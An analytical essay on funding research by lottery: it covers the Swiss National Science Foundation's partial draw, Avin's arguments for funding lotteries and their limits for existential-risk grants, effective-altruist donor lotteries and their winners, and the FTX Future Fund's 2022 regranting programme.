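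A later figure comes from *An almost fair system under stress*, an undated article in the Swiss research magazine Horizons, written after the release of ChatGPT. It says 4.5% of project applications had been decided by lot up to then, which would be about 16 in a round of 353. Official counts are harder to find. SNSF's *Annual report 2021*, for instance, records 6,274 applications evaluated and 2,828 approved in the first year of the new rule, but not how many went to a draw.

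The draw became part of a larger reform in 2022. SNSF's *Evaluation enhanced and standardised* describes a common procedure for nearly all schemes. Panel members vote individually on a scale from 1 to 9 and see each other's grades only after everyone has voted. Staff then use a Bayesian method to rank the proposals from these votes. The research council, rather than the panel, now decides who gets the money. It sets the funding line, knowing the budget, and may call for a draw. This separation probably matters more than the draw, because the people who argue over a proposal can no longer move the line to get it funded.

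SNSF's rules still allowed a draw in late 2026, though in more cautious language than the paper's. Its *Evaluation procedure* permits one if the funding line runs through a group of proposals of "exactly the same scientific quality". It does not mention the width of an interval, and the responsible committee may instead fund nobody in the group. Officials therefore have a good deal of discretion over whether to hold a draw. A fixed, published interval would limit that discretion and let applicants check whether a draw had been due.

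The foundation has since had the whole procedure evaluated. SNSF's *Evaluation of the Unified Evaluation Procedure and standardised CV format* lists random selection as one of the procedure's four key elements. The evaluation found broad support for reform in every group consulted, and suggested that people might have more confidence in the procedure if they better understood how its elements fit together.

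Egger promised in 2021 that the foundation would follow the careers of the draw's winners and losers. This comparison would be as fair as the one in the study of New Zealand's Explorer Grants, but it would need roughly 700 people to detect a 20% rise in publications. At 13 draw entrants per large round, that would take more than fifty rounds.

### Why unorthodox work gains little

The Swiss rule is badly suited to helping risky or unusual ideas, which reviewers tend to mark down. Supporters of lotteries often hope they will help such ideas, and Bieri listed this among the possible benefits when he spoke to Trentacosti. But a proposal enters the Swiss draw only if it scores almost well enough to win, so one that most of the panel thinks too strange is rejected beforehand. The proposals in the draw have nearly the same scores by design. Redirecting three grants in 106 among them can hardly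 change what kind of science Switzerland funds, and the panels' scores still decide about 95 in every 100 applications.

Heyard and colleagues recommend a statistical model that assumes the same amount of noise for every proposal. A proposal that half the panel admires and half dislikes therefore gets about as wide an interval as one that everybody finds middling, as long as their averages and numbers of votes match. Yet strong disagreement is one of the few signs in the scores that an idea may be unorthodox. The team also tested versions in which the noise can differ between proposals. One ranked proposals slightly more accurately in the simulation, but the team preferred the simpler model. With the more flexible version, a divisive proposal would have a wider interval and could enter the draw from further below the funding line.

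In 2019 the foundation started Spark, a separate scheme for unconventional ideas. Reviewers don't know who the applicants are, and grants are for up to 100,000 francs and last up to a year. According to Horizons, 80% of applicants in the first year had never applied to the foundation before. Spark changes who applies and what reviewers can see, which seems a more direct way to reach outsiders than a draw among near-ties.

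A lottery among all eligible proposals would give chance a much larger role. If A, B, C and D in the worked example all passed a quality check and entered one draw for the two grants, each would have an even chance, including D, which the Swiss rule rejects, and A, which is almost certainly the best of the six. Goldberg and colleagues regard this as a serious defect, because a funder could reject a proposal that is clearly better than one it accepts. The Swiss rule avoids this by ranking every proposal first, but assessors must still make fine distinctions and applicants have as much reason as before to polish their proposals.

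Funders can also combine the two. Horizons describes the Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas Programme, in which reviewers choose twelve projects outright and the fund then draws twelve more at random from the remaining applications they judged to be high quality. The strongest proposals are certain to be funded, as in Switzerland, but chance decides half the grants rather than a few per cent. To enter the draw, an unusual project still has to convince reviewers that it is good, but it doesn't have to score within a few hundredths of a point of the winners.

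## Random selection for existential-risk grants: the argument and its limits

Shahar Avin, a philosopher of science, has made one of the most detailed cases for funding research partly by lottery. Avin was also a postdoctoral researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which publicised the idea in *Science funding is a gamble so let’s give out money by lottery*. Avin's papers are about public money for basic research and don't propose lotteries for existential-risk grants, so anyone applying the argument to those grants has to check whether it still works.

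In *Mavericks and Lotteries*, Avin (2018) traces how several academic fields independently arrived at the idea of random selection. Their combined argument is that reviewers are bad at predicting which projects will succeed, panels favour familiar ideas, and applicants use up much of a grant's value competing for it.

### How well reviewers predict

Funders seldom learn what rejected projects would have achieved, so it is hard to test directly whether reviewers pick the best ones, but much easier to test whether reviewers agree. The most thorough measurement of agreement that Avin found for *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds* (2018) was by Nicholas Graves and two colleagues. They used the scores that panels of seven, nine or eleven people gave 2,705 proposals at Australia's main medical research funder in 2009. For each proposal, they repeatedly drew a new set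 of scores at random from the panel's scores, allowing repeats, and recalculated the average. For example, scores of 3, 3, 4, 4, 6, 7 and 9 average 5.14, but one possible redraw averages 5.57. The spread of these averages shows how easily a slightly different panel could have changed the result.

On this test, 9% of the proposals were always above the funding line, 61% were always below it, and 29% were only sometimes funded. Avin concludes that panels already run something close to a lottery for the middle group, but more expensively and without admitting it. That seems right, but the panels also sorted 70% of the proposals consistently, and a draw among all of them would discard that information. The consistent decisions may still be wrong, though, because reviewers can share a prejudice.

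The evidence on how accurately reviewers judge proposals is disputed. In 2015, Danielle Li and Leila Agha analysed more than 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health and found that projects with better review scores produced more publications, citations and patents. A year later, Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalysed the roughly 100,000 of those grants that reviewers had placed in the top fifth, and found that scores within that group predicted productivity poorly. Neither analysis covers rejected projects. The two findings can both be true if reviewers can tell good proposals from mediocre ones but not excellent ones from good ones.

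In *Research Funding*, Fang and Casadevall (2016) propose a modified lottery among the most meritorious proposals. They add that reviewers' biases matter more when a funder can fund only a small share of applications.

But poor prediction alone doesn't justify a draw. When Conall Boyle proposed lotteries for selecting job candidates and pupils in 1998, statisticians objected that the higher scorer is still more likely to be the better one. The same objection applies to the Swiss draw. Boyle answered that a test may stop distinguishing people above a certain level, and that it may systematically miss rare abilities it wasn't designed to measure. So a lottery's supporters seem to need to show either that reviewers can't tell better proposals from worse ones at all, or that they tend to favor the worse ones.

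### Whether panels favour the familiar

Kevin Boudreau and colleagues found evidence of such a lean in 2016. An independent librarian assigned keywords to research proposals, and the team measured what share of each proposal's keywords were new to the literature. Reviewers gave the highest scores when about half the keywords were new, and scores fell steeply once more than 70% were. Avin points out that unfamiliarity seems to have biased reviewers rather than made them disagree more. If so, adding reviewers wouldn't help, because they would tend to make the same mistake.

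Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* uses a computer simulation to estimate the loss this bias could cause. Each square on a grid represents a possible research project, with similar projects close together, and a square's height is how much the result would eventually contribute to human well-being. Scientists work on a square for two to seven years and then try to move to the highest neighbouring one. When their grants end, they compete with newcomers for funding, and about one candidate in five wins. Finishing a project uses up the value of its square. A major discovery also lowers the value of the surrounding squares and creates a new hill elsewhere.

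The simulated review panel can judge only projects within two squares of earlier work, and it picks the most valuable of those and rejects everything else. Over 50 simulated years on large grids, a plain lottery produced much more value than this panel, because the panel kept sending people back to areas that others had largely exhausted. The panel caught up with the lottery when it could judge projects further from earlier work. A mixed system, which gave half the grants to the best familiar projects and half by lottery to unfamiliar ones, stayed ahead of the panel even when reviewers could judge projects four or five squares away.

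Existential-risk research resembles the large grid in some ways, since the field is young and has few researchers and many untried approaches. But much of the simulation's result follows from the assumption that the panel rejects every unfamiliar project. Avin defends this assumption with Boudreau's findings, which is reasonable for conventional science panels but less so for funders who backed AI safety when most people thought it strange. The simulation also assumes that all scientists are equally skilled and that no project can have negative value. Avin warns against basing policy directly on a single idealised model.

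### What competing for grants costs

The cost argument comes from contest theory, the branch of economics that studies how much people spend trying to win prizes. Kevin Gross, who co-wrote the best-known paper applying it to grants, told the University of Washington (2019) that contests suit a sponsor who wants what the contestants make. Netflix, for example, could use the winning entry from its contest for a better film-rating algorithm, whereas a research funder has no use for the grant applications themselves.

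*Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (2022) sets out a very simple case. A funder has one grant worth v to whoever gets it, n equally good scientists apply, and each one's chance of winning is their share of the total effort. If each scientist chooses the effort that serves them best, the standard solution is

total cost of effort = v × (n − 1)/n

With two applicants, the total effort spent applying is worth half the value of the grant, and with ten it is worth 90%. If the grant is worth v and the research is worth 1.2v to society, the net benefit with ten applicants is 0.3v. A lottery that took no effort to enter would preserve the full 1.2v.

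In this case the draw has no drawback, because the applicants are all equally good. Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, used a richer model in which the funder uses proposals to find the more promising ideas. They found that the wasted effort can be comparable to the total scientific value of the funded research. Gross described the process to NC State as a vicious cycle, in which everyone works harder to outdo everyone else while the amount of research funded stays the same. A draw gives applicants less reason to polish their proposals, because passing a review that brings only a one-in-three chance of money is worth about a third as much as a certain grant. But the funder has to accept some lower-ranked projects.

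Writing proposals takes considerable work in practice, though less than in the models' worst cases. Avin cites a survey by Danielle Herbert and colleagues of people who applied to the same Australian funder in 2012. The researchers estimated that the round's 3,570 proposals took 550 working years, worth about 14% of the funder's budget. At a success rate of 21%, that is almost nine months of work for each grant awarded. Extra time seems to have helped applicants very little, as ten more days on a proposal raised its chance of success by 2.8% at most.

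Some of the work that goes into proposals also has value. *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* argues that scientists develop and share ideas while they write proposals, even when they don't win. Most applicants to New Zealand's Explorer Grants also spent as long on their proposals as they would have without the lottery. A lottery would probably save even less time for existential-risk grants, because Coefficient Giving usually finds its grants itself.

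### The proposal for effective altruism

Internal critics brought the idea of a grant lottery to effective altruism. *Doing EA Better*, by an anonymous group of members writing after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, suggests awarding a proportion of EA funds by lot. Funders would first remove the worst proposals and those made in bad faith, and would later compare the results with those of ordinary grantmaking. The group marked this as one of the ideas it was less sure about. Cremer's earlier list, *EA Structural Reforms*, proposes making decisions collectively and having randomly selected people review a committee's choices, but it doesn't include a grant lottery.

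No existential-risk or AI safety funder appears to have chosen among grant applications by lottery. The case for doing so therefore depends on evidence from ordinary science and on how similar the two fields are.

Avin names several kinds of research for which a lottery is a poor choice, and some are common in existential-risk work. One is research with a narrow aim and a short deadline, such as work on an epidemic already under way. Much AI safety work has a similar deadline if powerful systems are only a few years off. Another is work whose effect depends heavily on who does it, which is true of most attempts to influence governments. Avin also excludes very expensive projects, which need money for many years. Avin does not list projects that could do serious harm, although they are probably the biggest difference between existential-risk work and other research.

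### Ten proposals and three grants

A small example shows how much it matters if some projects are far more valuable than others, or harmful. Suppose a funder can support three of ten proposals. One would be worth 100 and the other nine would be worth 1 each, but the funder doesn't know which one is worth 100.

In a draw, every proposal has a 30% chance of being funded. The ten proposals are worth 109 in total, so the draw yields 0.3 × 109 = 32.7 on average. Suppose instead that a panel funds the best proposal only half the time. It gets 100 + 1 + 1 = 102 when it succeeds and 3 when it fails, for an average of 52.5, which is about 60% more than the draw.

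If one of the ordinary proposals is instead worth −50, the ten proposals are worth 58 in total, and the draw yields 17.4 on average. If the panel also funds the harmful proposal a tenth of the time, its average is (0.5 × 100) − (0.1 × 50) + (2.4 × 1) = 47.4. The last term covers the remaining grants, an average of 2.4, which go to ordinary proposals. The harmful proposal lowers the draw's average by about 15 points and the panel's by about 5.

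| How the funder chooses | Chance of funding the best proposal | Chance of funding the harmful one | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw among all ten | 30% | 30% | 17.4 |
| Draw after removing only the harmful one | 33% | 0% | 36.0 |
| Draw among the panel's top five | 42% | 9% | 40.0 |
| Panel's top three | 50% | 10% | 47.4 |

The row for the top five assumes that the panel's five highest-ranked proposals include the best proposal 70% of the time and the harmful one 15% of the time. Each of the five then has a three-in-five chance of a grant. Screening the proposals first removes most of the gap between the plain draw and the panel. But a draw among the top five can't beat funding the top three unless the panel's fourth and fifth choices are better on average than its first three.

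These numbers are invented, and the result depends most on the panel's 50% success rate. Nobody has published a comparable figure for existential-risk grantmakers. The example also ignores the cost of reviewing and assumes that the same people would apply under either system, although the British Academy's draw attracted many new applicants.

Without the harmful proposal, the draw does better on average whenever the panel's chance of funding the best proposal is below 30%. That could happen if the best idea is also the strangest. A panel that funded it 20% of the time would average 22.8, about ten points less than the draw. With the harmful proposal in the pool, though, the same panel would average about 20, compared with 17.4 for the draw, if its caution also kept its chance of funding the harmful proposal down to 5%.

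A draw can also beat a panel if reviewing is expensive. In the example without a harmful proposal, the review would have to cost more than 19.8 points, or 38% of what the panel achieves. If the proposals were nearly equal, with the best worth 2 instead of 100, the draw would average 3.3 and the panel 3.5, so a review costing more than about 6% of the panel's total would not be worthwhile. Ordinary science near a funding line probably looks more like this second case. Funders who believe a few projects do most of the good have much more reason to pay for judgement, even fairly bad judgement.

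Repeated rounds make a harmful proposal more likely to be funded eventually. If its backers keep applying, a project with a 30% chance in each draw has a 66% chance of being funded within three rounds. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, except that the repeated chances come from one funder's draws rather than from several funders. A panel would probably remember why it had rejected the project. A funder using a draw could keep a list of excluded proposals, but somebody would have to decide what went on it.

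### Who controls the screen

Nearly every serious proposal therefore puts some expert judgement before the draw. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* states that lotteries are reasonable only after an evaluation, and warns that reducing the role of peer review could damage public trust in research funding. This is a problem for critics who want to take power away from a small circle of advisers, because Coefficient's staff or those same advisers would still make most of the decisions if they screened existential-risk proposals as strictly as New Zealand's panels do.

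Avin's design limits the screeners' power. Each research area would publish minimum requirements for applicants, such as a doctorate or a few publications, and would offer more than one way to meet them. Applicants would write short proposals. Reviewers would fund the projects they knew to be very good, about 10% of the total, and reject the 50–60% they knew to be poor. Everything else would enter the draw, including projects they couldn't judge. Reviewers would have to tell each rejected applicant which past projects they had based their judgement on.

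That last rule would be especially useful in this field. A reviewer who found an idea odd would have no past failure to point to, so the idea would go into the draw. The rule works less well for dangerous projects, because the worst ones may have no precedent and explaining a rejection honestly might spread dangerous information. A funder could have one group judge only whether a proposal was competent, under Avin's rule, and let specialists from outside the usual funding circle veto it only on grounds of harm. The specialists would still have power, but they couldn't use it to favour projects they liked. In the example, a perfect harm check with no other screening would raise the draw's value from 17.4 to 36.0.

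The filter in *Doing EA Better* is much lighter, meant to catch only the worst proposals and those made in bad faith. It would leave more to chance, but it could easily let through a well-meant, competent project that is still dangerous.

Funders can also hold the draw before expert review. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* examines a German funding scheme that does this, and links the change to a larger share of women and a lower estimated cost. For existential-risk grants, one advantage is that experts would still check every project just before it gets money. They would also have fewer proposals to read, which would help in a field short of people able to vet grants. But if the draw kept five of the ten proposals in the example, it would eliminate the best one half the time, and even a perfect panel could not then fund it.

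### A small pool of applicants

*Doing EA Better* suggests that a funder could run a lottery for part of its budget and see how the projects turn out. The field may be too small for the results to be informative. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made mostly small grants within effective altruism, paid out 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023). It accepted 37.4% of all applications, and 50% of those it didn't reject at first glance. That implies roughly 870 applications in sixteen months, of which about 650 got a closer look.

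In the example, one in ten of the grants awarded by lot goes to an outstanding project, compared with one in six of the panel's grants. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a funder would need about 400 grants of each kind. The Long-Term Future Fund would have needed more than three years to make that many. People would also have to agree later on which projects had been outstanding, and with existential risks they often couldn't. A project that helped prevent a pandemic may look just like one that did nothing, because in both cases no pandemic happened.

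A draw is also useful only when a funder has more good applications than it can fund. The Long-Term Future Fund was funding half of the applications it looked at closely, so if it considered only slightly more than half of them good enough, a draw would have made little difference. The Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund's first round is a better fit, because it had far more promising applications than it could fund. If its advisers couldn't rank them with any confidence, drawing lots among them would have reduced the quality of its grants very little and avoided some argument.

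## Donor lotteries: one contributor directs the whole pool

In a donor lottery, contributors pay into a pool, and one of them, picked at random, decides where all of it goes. The winner must give the money to charity. Some science funders also use lotteries, but they draw among applicants rather than donors.

Carl Shulman proposed the idea in *Creating donor advised fund lottery* (2016) to help small donors. They struggle to justify 1,000 hours of research for a $1,000 donation, and $1,000 can't pay for a new post or start an organisation. A donor who thinks that a hundred times the money would do more than a hundred times the good should prefer a 1% chance of directing $100,000 to directing $1,000 for certain. Such a donor could gamble at a casino instead, but taxes and, to a lesser extent, the casino's profit would take a large cut.

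In a donor lottery nobody takes a cut. A gift of c to a pool of P buys a chance c/P of directing P, so the sum that a contributor directs on average is

(c/P) × P = c

which is what the contributor paid in.

### The first draw and the guarantor

Shulman asked Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to host a trial in the winter of 2016–17. Christiano had a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity. Donors to such a fund give the money permanently, get the tax deduction immediately, and can take years to recommend grants. The charity legally owns the money and may refuse a recommendation, so the contributors had no binding contract and relied on Christiano's reputation.

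Eighteen people put in a total of $45,650, in sums from $100 to $5,050, according to Christiano's *Donor lottery details*. Christiano gave each of them a block of numbers between 0 and about 1.1 trillion, in proportion to the gift. Before the draw, Christiano planned to tweet a hash, a short code computed from the text of the terms, so that any later change to them would show. The winning number came from a US government service that publishes a new random number every minute. At noon Pacific time on 15 January 2017, the number was 55,689,239,567, which fell in the first block, from 0 to about 121.6 billion. That block belonged to Timothy Telleen-Lawton, who had given $5,050 and had an 11% chance of winning. Christiano spent three to four hours organising the lottery.

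Christiano had first promised a pot of $100,000, planning to cover whatever contributors didn't, but cut the pot to what they had given. That guaranteed that one of them would win and removed the risk to Christiano's own fund. Later lotteries went back to fixed pots with a guarantor, a backer who in effect holds all the unsold tickets. Baka, Kuhn and Buonanno (2024), in *The 2024 Giving What We Can Donor Lottery is now open*, announced a pot of $200,000, and 21 donors contributed $108,578. There was a 54.3% chance that one of them would win, in which case the guarantor had to add the missing $91,422. Otherwise, the guarantor would gain the $108,578. The guarantor's expected loss (54.3% of $91,422) and expected gain (45.7% of $108,578) are both about $49,600, so a guarantor loses nothing on average but must be rich enough to cover the shortfall when a donor wins.

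Some people hesitate to enter because a stranger with bad judgement might win. In a discussion under *Should donor lottery winners write reports?*, Shulman replied that with a fixed pot, the stranger's chance and prize stay the same whoever else enters. Without a guarantor, each new entry makes the prize larger and everyone else's chance smaller, so the average sum each stranger directs doesn't change. Shulman allowed that entering could still matter if larger sums make harmful donors more effective.

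### What pooling saves

Suppose 100 donors have $1,000 each, and 50 hours of study would make a gift of any size do 20% more good. If all of them study separately, they spend 5,000 hours to get that improvement on their combined $100,000. If they hold a lottery and only the winner studies, they get the same improvement with 50 hours of study.

Few people would really spend the 5,000 hours. A lone donor would add $200 of value by working 50 hours, or $4 an hour, whereas the winner adds $20,000 in the same time, or $400 an hour. Suppose study raises a gift's value by a fraction g and takes h hours worth w dollars each. Study is worthwhile for a lone donor giving c dollars only when gc is greater than hw, and for a winner directing a pool of P dollars only when gP is greater than hw. So the lottery's practical benefit is more that somebody studies the question at all than that it saves 4,950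 hours.

The example assumes that the winner does the work. If only half of winners did, the average value would be $110,000. It also assumes that a dollar does as much good in a grant of $100,000 as in one of $1,000. If the larger sum is harder to use well and the average dollar loses a sixth of its value, the gain disappears, since five-sixths of 1.2 is 1. A donor who supports a tiny group that needs $10,000 may well do better to give it that amount than to take a 10% chance of giving it $100,000.

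The case for a lottery also depends on donors being unable to copy each other's research. If one donor published 50 hours of research and the other 99 trusted it, all 100 would get the full benefit without a lottery. Shulman answered that some research doesn't transfer, because readers need time to judge whether to trust it. That is true, but it probably applies less to a small community whose members already know one another's work.

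Fifty hours is realistic. Adam Gleave, who won $100,000 in the second lottery, spent about 45 hours on the decision. Nobody has measured the improvement, so the figure of a fifth is a guess, although it is close to the 25% that the organisers of the 2020 lottery suggested for someone who only finds a better charity within the same cause.

### The winners and their grants

The Centre for Effective Altruism took over the lottery for its second year, and the charity Giving What We Can later ran it. Giving What We Can's *Donor Lottery* lists 16 draws between January 2018 and January 2025, with pots of $20,000 to $2 million. The table shows the first draw and the later winners who are publicly known or anonymous.

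| Draw | Pot | Winner | What is public about the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | $45,650 | Timothy Telleen-Lawton | Full report: two grants |
| January 2018 | $100,000 | Adam Gleave | Full report: four grants |
| January 2019 | $500,000 | Ross Rheingans-Yoo | Two reports: $366,400 granted by December 2020 |
| January 2020 | $500,000 | Beth Barnes | One grant of $40,430 by November 2020 |
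| January 2020 | $100,000 | Echo Nolan | No report known |
| January 2021 | $500,000 | Patrick Brinich-Langlois | A list of options, July 2021 |
| January 2022 | $2,000,000 | Anonymous | No report known |
| January 2022 | $500,000 | Lorenzo Buonanno | No report known |
| January 2025 | $200,000 | Anonymous | No report known |

With about $5,000 to give, Telleen-Lawton would have spent a couple of hours choosing among familiar organisations. *Donor Lottery Debrief* (2020) describes how Telleen-Lawton instead used the larger sum to look for projects that would change their plans because of the money. The Czech Association for Effective Altruism, a volunteer group, received $25,000, which allowed it to employ one person full time. Telleen-Lawton had met its leaders while teaching at workshops they hosted, and estimates that the group would otherwise have needed at least eight more months to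 do so. The other $23,500 went to Epidemic Forecasting, which gave decision-makers forecasts during the Covid-19 pandemic. The grants total more than the original pot because the money had grown by almost $3,000.

This took over three years. Telleen-Lawton thinks the delay may have been a significant drawback, and that investing the money properly would have earned at least $5,000 more. Telleen-Lawton considers it a more serious mistake not to have told people that there was money to give away, since neither recipient knew until Telleen-Lawton or a friend found them.

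In *2017 donor lottery report*, Gleave (2018) explained his reasoning to other donors, partly because several of the organisations he chose still needed money. He gave the $100,000 he won to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, AI Impacts, a group researching the suffering of wild animals, and ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. Of the winners who reported in full, only Gleave gave most of his grants to groups working on catastrophic risks or advanced AI.

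Rheingans-Yoo, a trader in Hong Kong, had expected to do the same with $500,000. *2018-19 Donor Lottery Report, pt. 1* gives the reasons for the change of mind: large donors already covered work on the far future and knew it better, and someone living far from San Francisco and London could hardly judge the people involved. Rheingans-Yoo instead directed $165,000 to affiliates of the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat.

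When the pandemic came, Rheingans-Yoo gave $100,000 to Fast Grants, which funded Covid research within days of an application. Another $80,000 went to a network that helped policymakers share reviews of evidence, and $21,400 went to two smaller efforts. According to *2018-19 Donor Lottery Report, pt. 2*, Rheingans-Yoo had not checked what the evidence network achieved, and wished that Fast Grants had received all the remaining money. Nearly two years after the draw, Rheingans-Yoo had still not decided where to give $133,600.

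Later winners have published much less. Barnes's one known grant paid for a year of AI safety research in France. In *What would you do if you had half a million dollars?*, Brinich-Langlois asked other effective altruists for advice and listed options that included two existing funds, a fund that might invest for centuries, and hiring someone to decide. Brinich-Langlois had already procrastinated, leaving the money uninvested for about three months. The final choice doesn't seem to be public.

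Three winners, all of whom won by January 2019, have reported in detail on grants they made. The grants they describe total about $515,000. Giving What We Can puts total winnings since 2018 at $4.7 million, so the reports cover only about 11% of that money. The reports are the winners' own accounts, and none compares the grants with what the contributors would have funded separately.

The pots in all 16 later draws add up to $7.4 million, well above the $4.7 million in winnings, presumably because the guarantor won some of the draws. The guarantor won the $100,000 pot in January 2022, according to *The 2021 EA Funds Donor Lottery is now open*. It probably also won the $2 million and $500,000 pots a year later, because the winners in the table account for $4.4 million of the winnings since 2018.

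### Whether winners should publish

Reports are scarce partly because the organisers told entrants that they didn't have to publish anything. They worried that people would stay away if winning meant writing a long public defence. *Should donor lottery winners write reports?* used a rough model to estimate that the benefits of a report were about 300 times the costs, with most of the benefit coming from other donors using the information. Its author became much less sure after a reader, Denise Melchin, suggested that people might trust a winner's opinion too much because it was backed by a large sum.

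Another commenter thought that having to write reports pushes winners towards grants that are easy to defend in public, even though winners' advantage lies in backing small, new or risky projects that they know through personal contacts. The commenter guessed that grants to such projects could do two to ten times as much good. Somebody replied that having to explain grants also prevents those with no good justification, public or private, and that most entrants probably lack the contacts to find exceptional projects. Both of Telleen-Lawton's grants came through colleagues and friends, which fits the first view, while Rheingans-Yoo's failure to find anything similar from Hong Kong fits the second.

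### A random contributor or an expert fund

Small donors can also save research time by giving to an expert fund, whose managers choose the grants. Critics of donor lotteries think funds work better because they pick managers for their skill and keep their experience, while each lottery starts again with somebody new. One critic doubted that a random effective altruist could beat a fund manager after a 40-hour week of research. A few months of work, or about 500 hours, might be enough, but that is a lot of time for a pot of $150,000. Even if the winner's choice were a fifth better than the fund's, the gain would be worth $30,000, or only $60 per hour of research.

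Supporters reply that a winner can always pass the money to the fund, but this option helps only if winners know when to use it. Suppose three winners in four pass the money on and the fourth finds grants worth 40% more than the fund's. The lottery then does 10% better than the fund on average. If the fourth winner is instead overconfident and chooses grants worth 40% less, the lottery does 10% worse.

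There is little sign that winners pass the money on to other grantmakers. Brinich-Langlois observed that earlier winners who wrote about their decisions had given directly to charities. Passing the money on may feel like wasting the win, though people can enter anonymously to reduce that pressure. Rheingans-Yoo considered giving to the Long-Term Future Fund, which has since closed, but found its likely next grants as hard to judge as the charities themselves. Still, $115,000 of Rheingans-Yoo's grants went to two projects that passed the money on to others, so a winner can choose some recipients directly and leave other choices to someone else.

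Giving directly to a fund seems better for someone who trusts that fund and does not want to research where to give. The case for the lottery is stronger for people who would otherwise pick familiar charities after an hour's reading, and for those who suspect that the funds share a blind spot.

### Fewer people looking

Another criticism is that a lottery replaces many small searches with one larger one. Each winner has typically chosen only a handful of recipients, whereas a hundred donors might notice a local group or an odd idea that no winner would come across. Those donors would also get practice at judging charities. Lottery entrants may stop following the subject because they know they will probably lose.

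One of the organisers replied that many of the small searches would reach similar results, and another supporter of the lottery said that most small donors give to fairly well-established charities anyway. Telleen-Lawton's search, a couple of hours spent considering familiar names, is consistent with this. The organisers also advised people to keep giving part of their money directly, and one of them conceded that anyone with an unusual idea that nobody else would fund should fund it themselves instead of entering the lottery. This weakens the blanket advice to enter, because people with such ideas are often the ones a community would most like to direct a large pot.

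Winners could correct the main funders' errors if their own errors are different, but the evidence that they are different is mixed. Telleen-Lawton funded Epidemic Forecasting partly because institutional donors might have taken too long. But Rheingans-Yoo largely agreed with Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and began by reviewing recent grants from two effective altruist funds. The organisers offered to put winners in touch with those funds' managers, and Gleave later joined the committee of the Long-Term Future Fund. A lottery can add only limited variety when its entrants read the same research and ask the same experts.

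Unlike giving many people their own budgets, a donor lottery avoids the unilateralist's curse, because random choice doesn't favour the most optimistic contributor. If all contributors are equally likely to misjudge a harmful project, adding more of them doesn't make the project more likely to be funded. The charity holding the money can also refuse a grant, as the Centre for Effective Altruism did with partisan political organisations, but its checks mainly concerned legality and public benefit rather than safety. Telleen-Lawton preferred projects with an obviously low risk of harm and thought riskier ones were better suited to institutions with several reviewers.

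### Influence still follows money

A donor lottery changes who decides in any one draw, but not how much influence each contributor has on average. In the first draw, a person who gave $5,000 was fifty times as likely to win as one who gave $100, and someone with nothing to give had no chance. Five of the 18 contributors gave $5,000 or more, and there was a 55% chance that one of them would win. Critics who want more people to have a say over existential-risk funding would need a different rule, such as one ticket per person.

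The lottery also never involved the large fortunes that pay for most of the field. Seven years of winnings total about 1% of what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025, and much of the lottery money didn't go to existential-risk work.

The donor lottery itself relied on a wealthy backer. Shulman used charitable funds under his control to guarantee both pots in the lottery described in Sam Deere's *Announcing the 2019-20 Donor Lottery* (2019). By January 2023 the largest pot was $2 million. A benefactor then withdrew, for reasons the organisers said were unrelated to the lottery, and *The 2023 Giving What We Can Donor Lottery is now open* announced a single pot of $100,000. Giving What We Can held that draw in January 2024 and its last one a year later.

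Giving What We Can's *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* (2025) explains that the charity wanted to concentrate on persuading people to pledge part of their income. The charity offered its software and advice to a successor and held early talks with EA Funds and the Centre for Effective Altruism. In December 2025, someone who asked about that year's lottery was told that Giving What We Can wasn't running one and that people could organise their own, as Shulman and Christiano had. This suggests that nobody had taken over the lottery by then.

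## The FTX Future Fund's regranting programme of 2022

Regranting splits a large donor's money into many budgets, whereas a donor lottery gives one person the whole pool. Each budget goes to an independent person, called a regrantor, who can recommend grants without having to persuade a committee. In 2022, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX ran what was probably the largest trial of regranting in existential-risk funding.

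When the FTX Future Fund launched in late February, it planned to give away at least $100 million that year and thought it could give away as much as $1 billion. Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, led its team of four. Four people couldn't look closely at enough projects to spend that much, so they wanted to test methods that would work on a large scale.

### How a regrantor made a grant

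The FTX Future Fund invited a first cohort of 21 regrantors. Their budgets typically ran from $250,000 to a few million dollars and expired after about six months. When the fund called for more regrantors, it asked for people with good ideas that its staff would probably miss, and tended to prefer those who didn't already have easy access to money. It was less likely to approve grants to organisations that effective altruist funders already supported, because it mainly wanted to fund new things.

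Regrantors found the projects, dealt with the applicants and checked the quality of their own work. The staff then screened each recommendation, mainly for downside risk, conflicts of interest and the legal limits on what a charity can fund. They could veto any grant, but if they found no problems, they approved it and the fund paid the grantee directly.

The fund paid regrantors according to the quality and volume of their grants. Part of the pay depended on whether the fund later supported a project that the regrantor had started (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022, *Future Fund June 2022 Update*). This rewarded regrantors for spotting good projects early, but it also gave them a reason to pick projects the staff would like, which could have made their choices less independent.

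In early April the programme grew to more than 100 regrantors, with budgets starting at $100,000. The fund also signed up more than 50 recommenders, who had no budget but whose suggestions it treated with some deference. It set aside over $100 million for the two groups combined, and partly randomised who joined which version of the programme.

### What the first months produced

By mid-June the fund had made 262 grants and investments by three routes. The amounts are rounded.

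| Route | Grants and investments | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 |
| Open call for applications | 69 | $26 million | $380,000 |
| Chosen by staff | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million |
| All | 262 | $132 million | $504,000 |

Regrantors accounted for 64% of the grants but just under a quarter of the money. The staff directed more than half of the money, in 25 decisions.

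The regranted money was also less spread out than one might expect from the number of regrantors. More than half of them had made no grants, while a few had used up their budgets and received more. Eleven grants of $500,000 or more made up about three-quarters of the total. The largest, $5 million, went to Ought for Elicit, a research assistant based on a language model. Another of the eleven was a $1 million investment in Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company whose charitable offshoot became Manifund and later ran its own regranting programme. The 110 grants of under $50,000 came to only $2 million, and many of them paid for students to do summer research or for people to change careers.

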